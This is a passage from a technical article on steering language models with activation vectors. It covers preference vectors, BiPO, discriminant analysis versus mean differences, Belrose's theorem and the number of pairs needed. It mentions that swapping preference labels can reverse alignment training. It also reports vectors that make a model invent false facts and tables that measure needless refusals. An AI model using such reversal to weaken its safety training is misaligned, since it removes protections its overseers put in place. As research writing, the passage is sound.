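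Other work also suggests that a constant shift is only part of what training does. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* found that deactivating a model's most toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity from DPO. The paper was testing an earlier explanation, that DPO reduces toxicity by learning an offset that avoids activating these neurons. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a structural reason why fine-tuning and steering can differ. Fine-tuning a layer changes the update the layer adds to the residual stream, while steering after the layer acts on the stream's whole running total, so the two can express different functions.

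Constant shifts did better in image and video generators. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), fixed vectors recovered all of the gain from reinforcement learning on the video model Wan2.1. They did not fully match fine-tuning that taught a model to draw a subject it could not draw before. If language models are similar, a fixed direction may be enough to strengthen an existing tendency but not to teach a new skill.

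### Swapping the labels

Swapping chosen and rejected replaces every $\delta_i$ with $-\delta_i$. This flips the sign of the mean difference and of the log-odds $w\cdot\delta_i$ that the model gives to the label. If a linear reward model starts from zero and trains on the swapped labels, its weights at each step are the negative of those in the original training, and its final rewards are exactly opposite.

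The labels therefore offer no protection, since anyone can swap the two columns before training. Researchers already reverse the pairs in ordinary work. To make a model endorse a particular human value less, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) swaps the answers before DPO training and, in a separate steering test, subtracts the positive activations from the negative ones.

Swapping the labels in each pair exactly reverses only the first step of DPO, because later steps pass through a nonlinear network. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how close to opposite the changes in weights are after full training. They used a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and for each quality they trained one copy of a model on the original labels and another on the swapped labels.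 The cosine similarity between the two changes ranged from −0.47 for Mistral 7B to −0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

Random variation between training runs does not explain this, at least in the Llama model, where repeating a run with a different seed gave almost the same change (similarity of 0.998 or higher). Part of each change must therefore be common to both trainings. Since both use the same texts, this part may reflect the dataset's style or the fall in both answers' probability.

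### Preference vectors in weight space

Liang and colleagues use the oppositely trained copies to make alignment adjustable. For each quality, they subtract the weights of the copy trained on swapped labels from those of the copy trained on the original labels. They call the result a preference vector, and add it to the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1(\theta_{\text{helpful}+} - \theta_{\text{helpful}-}) + \eta_2(\theta_{\text{harmless}+} - \theta_{\text{harmless}-})$$

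Here $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are strengths that a user can change without retraining. The subtraction resembles a mean difference, but uses weights instead of activations. It cancels whatever the two training runs have in common. Scores on the two qualities varied smoothly with the strengths, and a strength of about 1 worked best.

The main comparison is with four other ways of combining helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward Soup averages the weights of separately trained models, and Safe-RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Both use reinforcement learning. BFPO and DPO-safe-first merge the two sets of labels into one ranking before training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness out of ten, and rated each model from 0 to 1 on how much it refused harmless factual questions.

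| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Needless refusal | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.19 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.21 | 19 |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.07 | 1 |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.07 | 1 |

Preference vectors made models more helpful and less prone to needless refusals than the two reinforcement-learning methods did, but also somewhat less harmless. Student volunteers, who ranked answers without knowing which model wrote them, saw a similar pattern. Preference vectors won 78% of comparisons on helpfulness. On harmlessness they won 52%, compared with 59% for Reward Soup.

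Adding further qualities brought more trade-offs. On Llama 3.2 3B, Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and supportive counselling, and scored the results with separately trained reward models. With helpfulness and harmlessness already in place, adding the honesty vector raised the honesty score from −1.17 to 0.35. Adding only the counselling vector instead lowered it from −1.17 to −1.86, and adding both brought it to −0.07. All four qualities still scored higher than in the starting model.

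The swapped-label copies seem to help. On Llama 3.1 8B, the full vectors scored 2.00 for helpfulness and 3.25 for harmlessness on the reward models, while vectors made only from the copies trained on the original labels scored 1.45 and 1.27. But subtracting two nearly opposite changes also produces a longer vector. If the two changes are equally long and have a similarity of −0.71, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either one. Some of the improvement may come simply from moving the weights further.

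### Training the steering vector itself

Cao and colleagues (2024) keep the model frozen and use a preference loss to train one steering vector, a method called bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). They were responding to a weakness they saw in averaged activations. Reading an answer and writing one are different tasks, so activations recorded while the model reads an answer may not show how to make it write one.

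Cao and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about buried gold, with option A to keep it secretly and option B to tell the authorities. To get a direction for seeking wealth, the averaging method records the activation at the letter "A" and subtracts the activation at "B". But when they appended "A" to the question, added the resulting vector and let Llama 2 continue, the model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the gold. The activation at "A" apparently represented an option in the question more than an intention to choose it.

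BiPO instead learns a vector $v$ that changes the probability of complete answers when added at one layer. Let $\Delta_T(v)$ be the resulting change in log-probability for the answer that shows the target behaviour, and $\Delta_O(v)$ the change for the opposite answer. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\beta\,[\Delta_T(sv) - \Delta_O(sv)]\big)$$

where the sign $s$ is +1 or −1 at random for each batch of pairs. When $s = +1$, training teaches $v$ to favour the target answer. When $s = -1$, the loss is the same as for swapped labels and the vector $-v$, so training teaches $-v$ to favour the opposite answer. The method thus builds the label symmetry into its objective.

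Training starts at $v = 0$, where the sign cancels and the first gradient is again minus a constant times a mean difference. Here the mean is of $g_T - g_O$, where $g$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to $v$. The ordinary mean difference measures where activations lie as the model processes each answer, while the gradient measures how moving them would change the probability of generating it. Cao and colleagues' objection rests on this distinction.

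In tests on Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 4 for made-up content, and adding the vector trained for that behaviour raised the average from 1.37 to 2.64. When asked whether NATO was a multinational rock band, the model agreed and praised its music with the vector added, but corrected the mistake with it subtracted. Four vectors for other traits left accuracy on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without steering.

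### Trained and averaged vectors compared

Cao and colleagues report that two averaging methods had much weaker effects than the trained vectors. One used answer letters, as in the gold example, and the other used complete answers. The second result matters more for ordinary preference data, which contain no answer letters, but the comparison is imperfect because the method with complete answers chose its layer by a separate automatic rule. If the trained vectors were longer, they would also have an advantage at the same multiplier.

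Their objection is also likely to matter more for some behaviours than for others. A one-letter cue to keep the gold may have little effect on a chat model that has learned to give ethical advice, whereas that training conflicts little with an example of a formal or brief answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that, across 36 datasets with 250 pairs each, averaged vectors steered better when the differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Checking for this helps predict whether averaging will work, and it takes little extra compute because it uses the same activations as the average. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also uses the geometry of activations to find out when a simple average is enough, on the grounds that trained vectors can give strong control but are harder to interpret and have more settings to tune.

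Preference-trained vectors can require considerable tuning. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* trained 32 BiPO vectors across two Llama models and a range of layers, and compared checkpoints from three stages of training, before choosing one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reduces the search by training its preference vectors at the layer already chosen for the averaged vector, which makes the comparison cleaner but may favour averaging.

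Training can also introduce its own distortions. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) adapted BiPO to imitate the styles of different tutors. Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, longer replies could contribute larger preference margins. At full strength, the vector pushed the model to keep writing when it should have stopped.

Several methods try to keep the benefits of training with less compute or better control. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests COLD-Steer, which approximates the change in activations that a single gradient step would cause. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes reference-free preference steering, which trains one vector both to induce and to suppress a concept, using a loss that needs no comparison with the original model. *YaPO* (2026) trains the vector on sparse-autoencoder features to make it easier to interpret.

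But training does not remove the limits of a single fixed vector. On Gemma 2 2B, *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found that a mean difference from UltraFeedback, a large and varied preference dataset, reduced a preference loss from 6.99 to 5.64, or to 5.39 when the difference was computed in sparse-autoencoder features. The paper argues that no fixed vector, including one from BiPO, can represent preferences that depend so much on context. It did not include BiPO in that comparison, but the argument is plausible because a trained vector is also the same for every prompt.

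## What the mean difference captures according to discriminant analysis

The mean difference depends only on the averages of two groups of activations. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, also uses the scatter around those averages, including which numbers in an activation tend to rise and fall together, so it usually gives a different direction. The LDA direction is better for telling the groups apart, but the mean difference is usually more useful for steering because it is the direction in which the groups' averages differ.

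### Fisher's criterion

Suppose we sort answers into flattering and plain ones using a single score, $w \cdot a$, where $a$ is an answer's activation and $w$ is a vector of weights. The average scores of the two groups differ by $w \cdot d$, where $d$ is the mean difference. Even a large gap separates the groups poorly if scores vary more than that within each group, so Fisher compared the gap with the variance within groups.

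That variance depends on the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, a table with one row and one column for each number in the activation. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual numbers within a group, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. The score has a within-group variance of $w^\top \Sigma w$, which gives Fisher's criterion:

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

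Multiplying $w$ by a constant leaves $J$ unchanged, so only the direction of $w$ matters. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(w^\top \Sigma w)\, d = (w \cdot d)\, \Sigma w$$

The two expressions in brackets are ordinary numbers, so $\Sigma w$ must lie along $d$. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives the solution:

$$w_{\text{LDA}} \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$$

The derivative is also zero wherever $w \cdot d = 0$, but $J$ is at its minimum of zero there, so this solution is the maximum. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier makes fewer errors than LDA with the right threshold.

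Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) prove in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the LDA direction and the mean difference coincide exactly when $d$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, a vector that $\Sigma$ stretches without turning. If $\Sigma d = sd$, then $\Sigma^{-1}d = d/s$, which points the same way as $d$. Conversely, if $\Sigma^{-1}d = cd$ for some number $c$, then multiplying both sides by $\Sigma$ gives $\Sigma d = d/c$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions the special case where $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Activations then scatter equally in every direction, and every nonzero vector is an eigenvector. In two dimensions, each group forms an elliptical cloud, and the directions agree when the line between the two centres is parallel to one of the ellipse's axes.

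Pham and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity between the two directions is at least the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ divided by the largest, so the directions are always less than 90 degrees apart. But if activations vary far more along some axes than along others, the bound is close to zero and allows the directions to be nearly perpendicular.

### An example with two numbers

In an invented example, two numbers in an activation respond to an answer's style. The first rises with flattery and also with informality, while the second rises with informality alone. Flattering and plain answers are equally informal on average, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1, and because informal answers tend to be high on both, their correlation is 0.8:

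$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}d = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

An answer with a high first number may be flattering or merely informal. LDA uses the second number to help tell which, by subtracting from the first number the part that informality would explain.

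Fan, Feng and Tong (2010), in *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, give the error rate of any such score for two equally common groups with normal distributions and the same covariance. With the threshold halfway between the group averages, it is

$$\text{error} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the LDA weights, the variance is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36.

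| | Mean difference (1, 0) | LDA (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between average scores | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation within a group | 1 | 0.6 |
| Share of answers misclassified | 31% | 20% |
| Change in the second number when added | 0 | −0.8 |

The advantage of LDA grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, LDA's error would fall to about 5%, while the mean difference's error would stay at 31%. Fan and colleagues point out that a feature that cannot separate the groups by itself can still be very useful alongside one that does. These figures assume that the covariance is known, but in practice it must be estimated from a limited number of pairs.

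For steering, the mean difference matches the change from plain to flattering answers better than the LDA direction does. Suppose the average plain answer is at (0, 0). Adding the mean difference moves it to (1, 0), where the average flattering answer lies. Adding the LDA direction moves it to (1, −0.8), which also makes the answer less informal, although flattering answers are on average no less informal than plain ones. Few flattering answers have a second number that low. Among those whose first number is 1, the second averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −0.8 is 1.3 standard deviations below the average. The negative weight that corrects for informality when reading an activation therefore has an unwanted effect when steering.

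### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had already encountered this problem when interpreting brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the recordings, and a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each recording channel. In the paper's simplest example, one channel picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The filter gives the two channels weights of equal size, but the pattern is (1, 0) because the signal reaches only the first channel.

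The weights can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, two groups differ only on the first channel, yet LDA's weights are (1, 2), so the channel that carries no information about the group gets twice as much weight. The weights are estimated correctly, and they raise the correlation with the group label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

A device that decodes a paralysed patient's intentions needs a good filter, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern, because a large filter weight may mark tissue unrelated to the function in question. Steering also needs the pattern, because it intervenes on the model's activations.

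Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter $w$ for a single signal can be converted into a pattern by multiplying it by the total covariance of the data, $\Sigma_x$. For two groups, this is the within-class covariance plus a term for the distance between the group averages. If $\pi$ is the share of examples in one group, then $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top$, and applying the conversion to LDA gives

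$$\Sigma_x \Sigma^{-1} d = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\, d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d\big)\, d$$

The expression in large brackets is a positive number, so the LDA filter's pattern is a positive multiple of the mean difference. In the flattery example with equal groups, the total covariance equals $\Sigma$ except for 1.25 in its top left corner. Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (0.61, 0), which lies along (1, 0). LDA therefore gives the weights that best reveal which group an example belongs to, while the mean difference shows what group membership changes.

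Haufe and colleagues' simulations supported the distinction. They used 64 channels, with a distractor making up 60% of the data and the signal of interest 10%. The patterns recovered from classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, as did the covariance between each channel and the group label, which for two groups is proportional to the mean difference. The classifiers' raw weights, which are filters, correlated at only 0.44 to 0.76 and varied much more across simulated datasets, because filters depend on the noise as well as the signal.

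The distractor in these simulations was unrelated to the label, which favours the mean difference. When two brain processes are correlated, the pattern for one will usually include channels that reflect the other. Haufe and colleagues add that no analysis of the data can show whether such a correlation comes from the brain or from the design of the experiment. A flattery direction will likewise include length if the flattering answers are longer.

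### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, drew a similar distinction for language models. They considered a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it, and a dataset in which both true and false statements vary in the unrelated feature. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, then finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. In the flattery example, each extra unit of informality raises the first number by 0.8 and the second by 1, so informality moves activations along (0.8, 1). The LDA direction (1, −0.8) is perpendicular to that.

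Their alternative, mass-mean probing, starts from the mean difference and comes in two versions:

$$p(x) = \sigma(d^\top x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\text{iid}}(x) = \sigma(d^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

Here $x$ is an activation with the dataset's average subtracted, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The version with $\Sigma^{-1}$ is LDA with its score turned into a probability. Marks and Tegmark prove that, under mild assumptions, its direction is on average the same as that of logistic regression. They use it only to classify statements of the same kind as those used to compute $d$ and $\Sigma$. For other statements, and for interventions, they use $d$ alone.

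They tested this on LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, using short factual claims such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". The version with $\Sigma^{-1}$ was about as accurate as logistic regression on familiar kinds of statement. The version without it generalised slightly better than logistic regression to new kinds. A likely reason is that the covariance correction is fitted to the scatter of one dataset, and another dataset may scatter differently. The unstable filters in the brain simulations are consistent with this explanation.

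But the mean difference also changes with the dataset. The direction from false to true claims about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the same claims with "not" inserted. Claims that one number was larger than another gave nearly the opposite direction to claims that it was smaller. Marks and Tegmark favour the explanation that the model represents truth, but also other features that accompany truth in one dataset and falsehood in another. The mean difference includes both truth and these other features. Consistent with this explanation, probes generalised better when trained on both statements and their opposites.

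### Directions between LDA and the mean difference

None of this shows how the later layers of a real model respond to each direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this directly with a range of directions that runs from near LDA to the mean difference:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

A very large $\lambda$ outweighs the covariance and leaves the mean difference, while a small one keeps most of the correction. Exact LDA was impossible because each activation contains more numbers than there were examples, so the estimated covariance has no inverse. $\lambda$ was measured in units of $\tau$, the within-group variance averaged over the numbers in an activation.

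Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how well each direction separated held-out texts and how much adding it changed the probabilities of true answers or positive words. They set the steering strength so that every direction disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction could look effective merely because it disrupted the model more.

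In all six combinations of model and property, reading worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where a random text with the property scored higher than a random text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was between 10 and 316 times $\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference.

The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. For the columns marked "matched", Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same kind of text for reading and steering. They chose the best intermediate direction on one part of the held-out data and measured its effect on another.

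| | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = \tau$, matched | Best intermediate | Best intermediate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

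For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, a direction that reads truthfulness almost perfectly has only about a quarter of the mean difference's steering effect. Much of this gap is due to geometry. The directions at $\lambda = \tau$ had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of each push was orthogonal to it. The limit on side effects allowed pushes along these directions to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as pushes along the mean difference, which was not enough to compensate.

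Intermediate directions at first seemed clearly better for sentiment, but matching the texts removed the gain in two of the three models. For Gemma on truthfulness, matching instead increased the gain. The best intermediate direction then had 1.87 times the effect of the mean difference, mainly because the mean difference had become much weaker. A modest covariance correction may therefore help in some settings, but no single value of $\lambda$ is reliably best.

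The gap between reading and steering was also smaller for a third property, whether a model can answer a trivia question. Steering towards "unknown" along the mean difference made Llama decline to answer 44 percentage points more often on questions it had given varying wrong answers to, while steering along the best probe direction raised the rate by 32 points. The figures were 30 and 28 in Qwen, and both were 18 in Gemma.

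*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers with the LDA direction. It computes $\Sigma^{-1}d$ from correct and fallacious chains of reasoning and adds it to steer the model towards the correct ones. This treats variation within each group as noise, which is right for classification, but removing that variation from the score tilts the vector towards components on which the groups may not differ. The truthfulness results in Llama and Qwen are a reason to compare such a vector with the plain mean difference before relying on it.

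A change of units shows why a probe's weights and a movement are different kinds of object. Recording the second number of an activation in units ten times smaller makes every movement along it ten times as large, but makes the weight a probe needs for it ten times smaller. Sadeghi and Becker had to allow for this when they carried directions from one model to another. If a matrix $M$ converts the first model's activations into the second's, it also converts a steering direction $d$ into $Md$. A probe's weights must instead be multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that converts activations back. Probes converted this way kept 81–91% of their performance above chance, while mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect. However, the conversion matrices were imperfect, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to them rather than to the models.

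### Belrose's worst-case theorem

The most efficient edit to an activation lies along the weights that the later layers apply to it. Suppose the later layers in the flattery example detected flattery with the LDA weights (1, −0.8). A push of length 1 along those weights would raise the flattery score by 1.28, while the same push along the mean difference would raise it by 1, so LDA would be the stronger choice, side effects aside. In practice, nobody knows the weights. Nora Belrose proved in a 2023 post on the blog of the research group EleutherAI that the mean difference is the best choice in the worst case.

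The theorem concerns linear predictors of the form $\beta \cdot x + \alpha$, which assign a score to each activation $x$. A loss function penalises a predictor for low scores on flattering answers and high scores on plain ones. The loss must be convex, as the common classification losses are. A predictor is admissible if its average loss is lower than that of every predictor that gives all activations the same score. The assumption is that whatever the model uses internally predicts the label at least this well.

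The first step is to show that every admissible predictor has $\beta \cdot d > 0$. If $\beta \cdot d \leq 0$, flattering answers score no higher on average than plain ones. Replacing each answer's score with its group's average cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both group averages with the overall average cannot increase it either, because the flattering answers' score rises or stays the same and the plain answers' score falls or stays the same. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor, so the original predictor wasn't admissible.

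The second step is the converse. Any $\beta$ with $\beta \cdot d > 0$ becomes admissible after suitable rescaling. Start from the best constant guess and add a small multiple $c$ of $\beta \cdot x$. With the logistic loss, and with $p$ as the share of flattering answers, the average loss initially changes at a rate of

$$-p(1-p)\,\beta \cdot d$$

per unit of $c$. This is negative, so a small enough positive $c$ gives a predictor that beats every constant guess.

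The last step compares edits. Adding a vector $u$ of length 1 changes the score by $\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points along $d$, the first step guarantees that this change is positive for every admissible predictor. If $u$ points exactly the opposite way, the change is always negative. Any other $u$ has a part $v$ that is perpendicular to $d$. Take $\beta = d - tv$, where $t$ is some positive number. Then $\beta \cdot d = \lVert d\rVert^2$, which is positive, so by the second step some positive multiple of $\beta$ is admissible. But

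$$\beta \cdot u = d \cdot u - t\lVert v\rVert^2$$

is negative once $t$ is large enough, and multiplying $\beta$ by a positive number does not change the sign. The edit therefore moves at least one admissible predictor the wrong way. Only the mean difference moves all of them the right way.

The flattery example shows how the LDA direction can fail. Suppose the later layers use the weights (1, 2). These weights detect flattery poorly, with an error rate of about 43%, but still better than chance. Adding the LDA direction (1, −0.8) changes their score by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so an edit meant to increase flattery reduces it. Adding the mean difference (1, 0) raises the score by 1.

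The theorem guarantees the sign of the change but not its size. Shrinking an admissible $\beta$ towards zero, with $\alpha$ set to the best constant guess, keeps it admissible but can make the effect of the edit arbitrarily small. The theorem also concerns a linear score at one layer, whereas the text the model produces depends on the computation in all the layers above.

Admissibility depends only on how well a predictor does on the given labels, whatever property it was meant to detect. This makes the mean difference robust to imperfect labels. EleutherAI's post gives the example of a truth dataset that contains human misconceptions, or a model that relies on a concept correlated with truth instead of truth itself. The edit still moves the model's own concept in the right direction, provided that a predictor of that concept beats a constant guess at the dataset's labels. But the same property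 prevents the mean difference from singling out one concept. If flattering answers tend to be longer, a predictor of length also beats a constant guess at the flattery label, so the edit is guaranteed to raise the length score too.

In the revised PALRS paper, La Cava and Tagarelli cite the theorem as proof of a stronger claim, that when a model represents a concept as a direction, no other linear method can find that direction with a smaller worst-case error. The theorem does not involve this error or assume that a true concept direction exists. Suppose flattery lies along (1, 0) and length along (0, 1), and the flattering answers in a dataset are higher by 1 on both. The mean difference is then (1, 1), 45 degrees from the flattery direction, and more pairs of the same kind would not bring it closer. Belrose's theorem still holds for this dataset, because moving along (1, 1) shifts the output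 of every admissible predictor of flattery the right way, including one that relies on length.

### Groups that differ in spread

If the two averages are equal, then $d = 0$ and no $\beta$ can satisfy $\beta \cdot d > 0$. By the first step of the proof, no linear predictor then beats a constant guess. The groups may still differ in other ways, as can easily happen in preference data. For example, labellers may reject some answers for being too short and others for being too long, so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length but the rejected ones vary much more.

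Pham and colleagues describe this situation with a model of superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An activation is a sum of features plus noise:

$$x = \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k v_k + \varepsilon$$

Each $v_k$ is a unit vector, and $f_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in a particular text. There are more features than dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be perpendicular. A feature unrelated to the label can therefore add variation along the direction in which the groups differ, and LDA corrects for this interference.

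Within each group, the strength of feature $k$ follows a normal distribution, and the features are independent of one another. Let $m_k$ be the feature's mean in the first group minus its mean in the second, and let $s_k$ be the same difference for its variance. Two quantities then summarise how the groups differ:

$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k v_k, \qquad \Delta_\sigma = \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k$$

The mean difference $d$ is a first-order statistic because it uses only averages. The number $\Delta_\sigma$ is a second-order statistic that measures the total difference in variance between the two groups. A feature with the same mean in both groups contributes nothing to $d$, even if its variance differs greatly.

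Suppose the length feature averages 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for chosen answers and 2 for rejected ones. The mean difference in length is then zero. LDA misses length too, because it multiplies the mean difference by a matrix, which leaves a zero difference at zero. A linear reward model would also miss it, since longer answers are chosen as often as they are rejected. But length still helps to tell the groups apart, because if they are equally large, calling an answer rejected whenever its length feature is more than 1 away from zero is wrong only about 21% of the time.

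No fixed steering vector could solve the problem either, because it shifts all activations equally and leaves their spread unchanged. To make answers moderate in length, an edit would have to shorten long answers and lengthen short ones, so it would have to depend on the activation.

The total variance gap $\Delta_\sigma$ is only a rough summary. If one feature varies more among chosen answers and another varies more among rejected ones, their contributions can cancel and leave the gap at zero. Pham and colleagues assume normal distributions for convenience, and note that their argument requires only that variances depend on the group. Assuming normality may still exaggerate how often a feature's variance differs between groups while its mean does not. In the usual account of superposition, a feature is absent from most texts and positive in the rest. If such a feature appears more often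 or more strongly in one group, its mean and variance usually both rise, and the mean difference captures at least part of the change.

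## How many pairs are needed

Belrose's theorem and the LDA formula treat the two group averages as known, but a preference dataset gives only estimates of them. Another sample of pairs from the same source would give slightly different averages, and so a different direction. The error in the direction depends on the number of pairs and on how much individual pairs vary compared with the average difference.

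### The sampling error

As before, $\delta_i$ is the chosen activation minus the rejected one for pair $i$, but $d$ now stands for the true average over all the pairs the source could supply. A sample of $n$ pairs gives the estimate

$$\hat d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i = d + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error. If the pairs are independent, each number in the average has $1/n$ of the variance it has in a single pair. Adding this up over all the numbers gives the expected squared length of the error:

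$$E\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{T}{n}$$

Here $T$ is the total variance of the differences, meaning the sum of the variances of all the numbers in $\delta_i$.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an error that spreads over many of them is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including $d$. The squared lengths then add up as in a right-angled triangle. Writing $S$ for the squared length of $d$, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is

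$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{S}{S + T/n}$$

Suppose $S = 4$ and $T = 400$. The average difference has length 2, and the difference for a single pair typically lies about 20 away from that average.

| Pairs | Squared length of the error | Cosine with the true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.30 | 72° |
| 100 | 4 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 18° |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.995 | 6° |

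At $n = T/S$, here 100 pairs, the error is as long as the true difference. Reaching a cosine of $c$ takes

$$n = \frac{T}{S}\cdot\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}$$

pairs, which in this example is 426 for a cosine of 0.9 and about 4,900 for 0.99.

The effect on steering depends on whether the vector is rescaled. The raw estimate from 10 pairs contains, on average, the whole true difference plus a random vector about 6.3 long, three times as long as the true difference. Adding this estimate pushes activations as far in the right direction as an exact vector would, but also pushes them much further in a random direction. PALRS, which uses 100 pairs, rescales every direction to a fixed length, so in this example only 71% of the push would be along the true difference. In one of the experiments described earlier, random vectors had no effect on a model's choices between tasks, so the main drawback of a noisy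 rescaled direction is probably weaker steering.

The approximation is poor when a few directions hold most of the variance. If nine-tenths of $T$ lay along a single direction, most of the error would too, and the cosine would vary widely from sample to sample.

### Estimating the ratio from the data

A sample provides estimates of both $S$ and $T$. The sum of the variances of the observed differences estimates $T$. The squared length of $\hat d$ overstates $S$ by about $T/n$, so subtracting that amount gives an estimate of $S$. With 100 pairs in the example, the squared length is about 8, and about 4 of that is error. Random labels would also give a squared length of about 4, so a long mean difference is not evidence of a real one.

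Another check is to split the pairs in half and compute a direction from each half. The errors of the two halves are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the directions is about $r = S/(S + 2T/n)$. The direction from all the pairs then has a cosine with the truth of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

With 100 pairs, the directions from the two halves in the example would have a cosine of 0.33, which implies a cosine of 0.71 between the full set's direction and the true one. Two separate samples of 100 pairs would give directions with a cosine of about 0.5, although both estimate the same direction. A moderate cosine between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they represent different behaviours, unless each comes from enough pairs.

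The ratio $T/S$ also determines how well individual pairs agree. If the differences have similar lengths, the average cosine between the differences from two pairs is about $S/(S+T)$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that a closely related measure of agreement predicted successful steering across 36 datasets. The average cosine also gives a rough guide to how many pairs are needed.

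| $T/S$ | Average cosine between two pairs | Pairs for a cosine of 0.71 | Pairs for 0.9 | Pairs for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 3 | 13 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10 | 43 | 93 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 426 | 926 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,263 | 9,256 |

### Why matching prompts helps

How the answers are paired doesn't change the average difference, but using the same prompts on both sides makes it more accurate, because the prompts' own contributions cancel instead of adding to the noise.

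In terms of variance,

$$T = T_{+} + T_{-} - 2C$$

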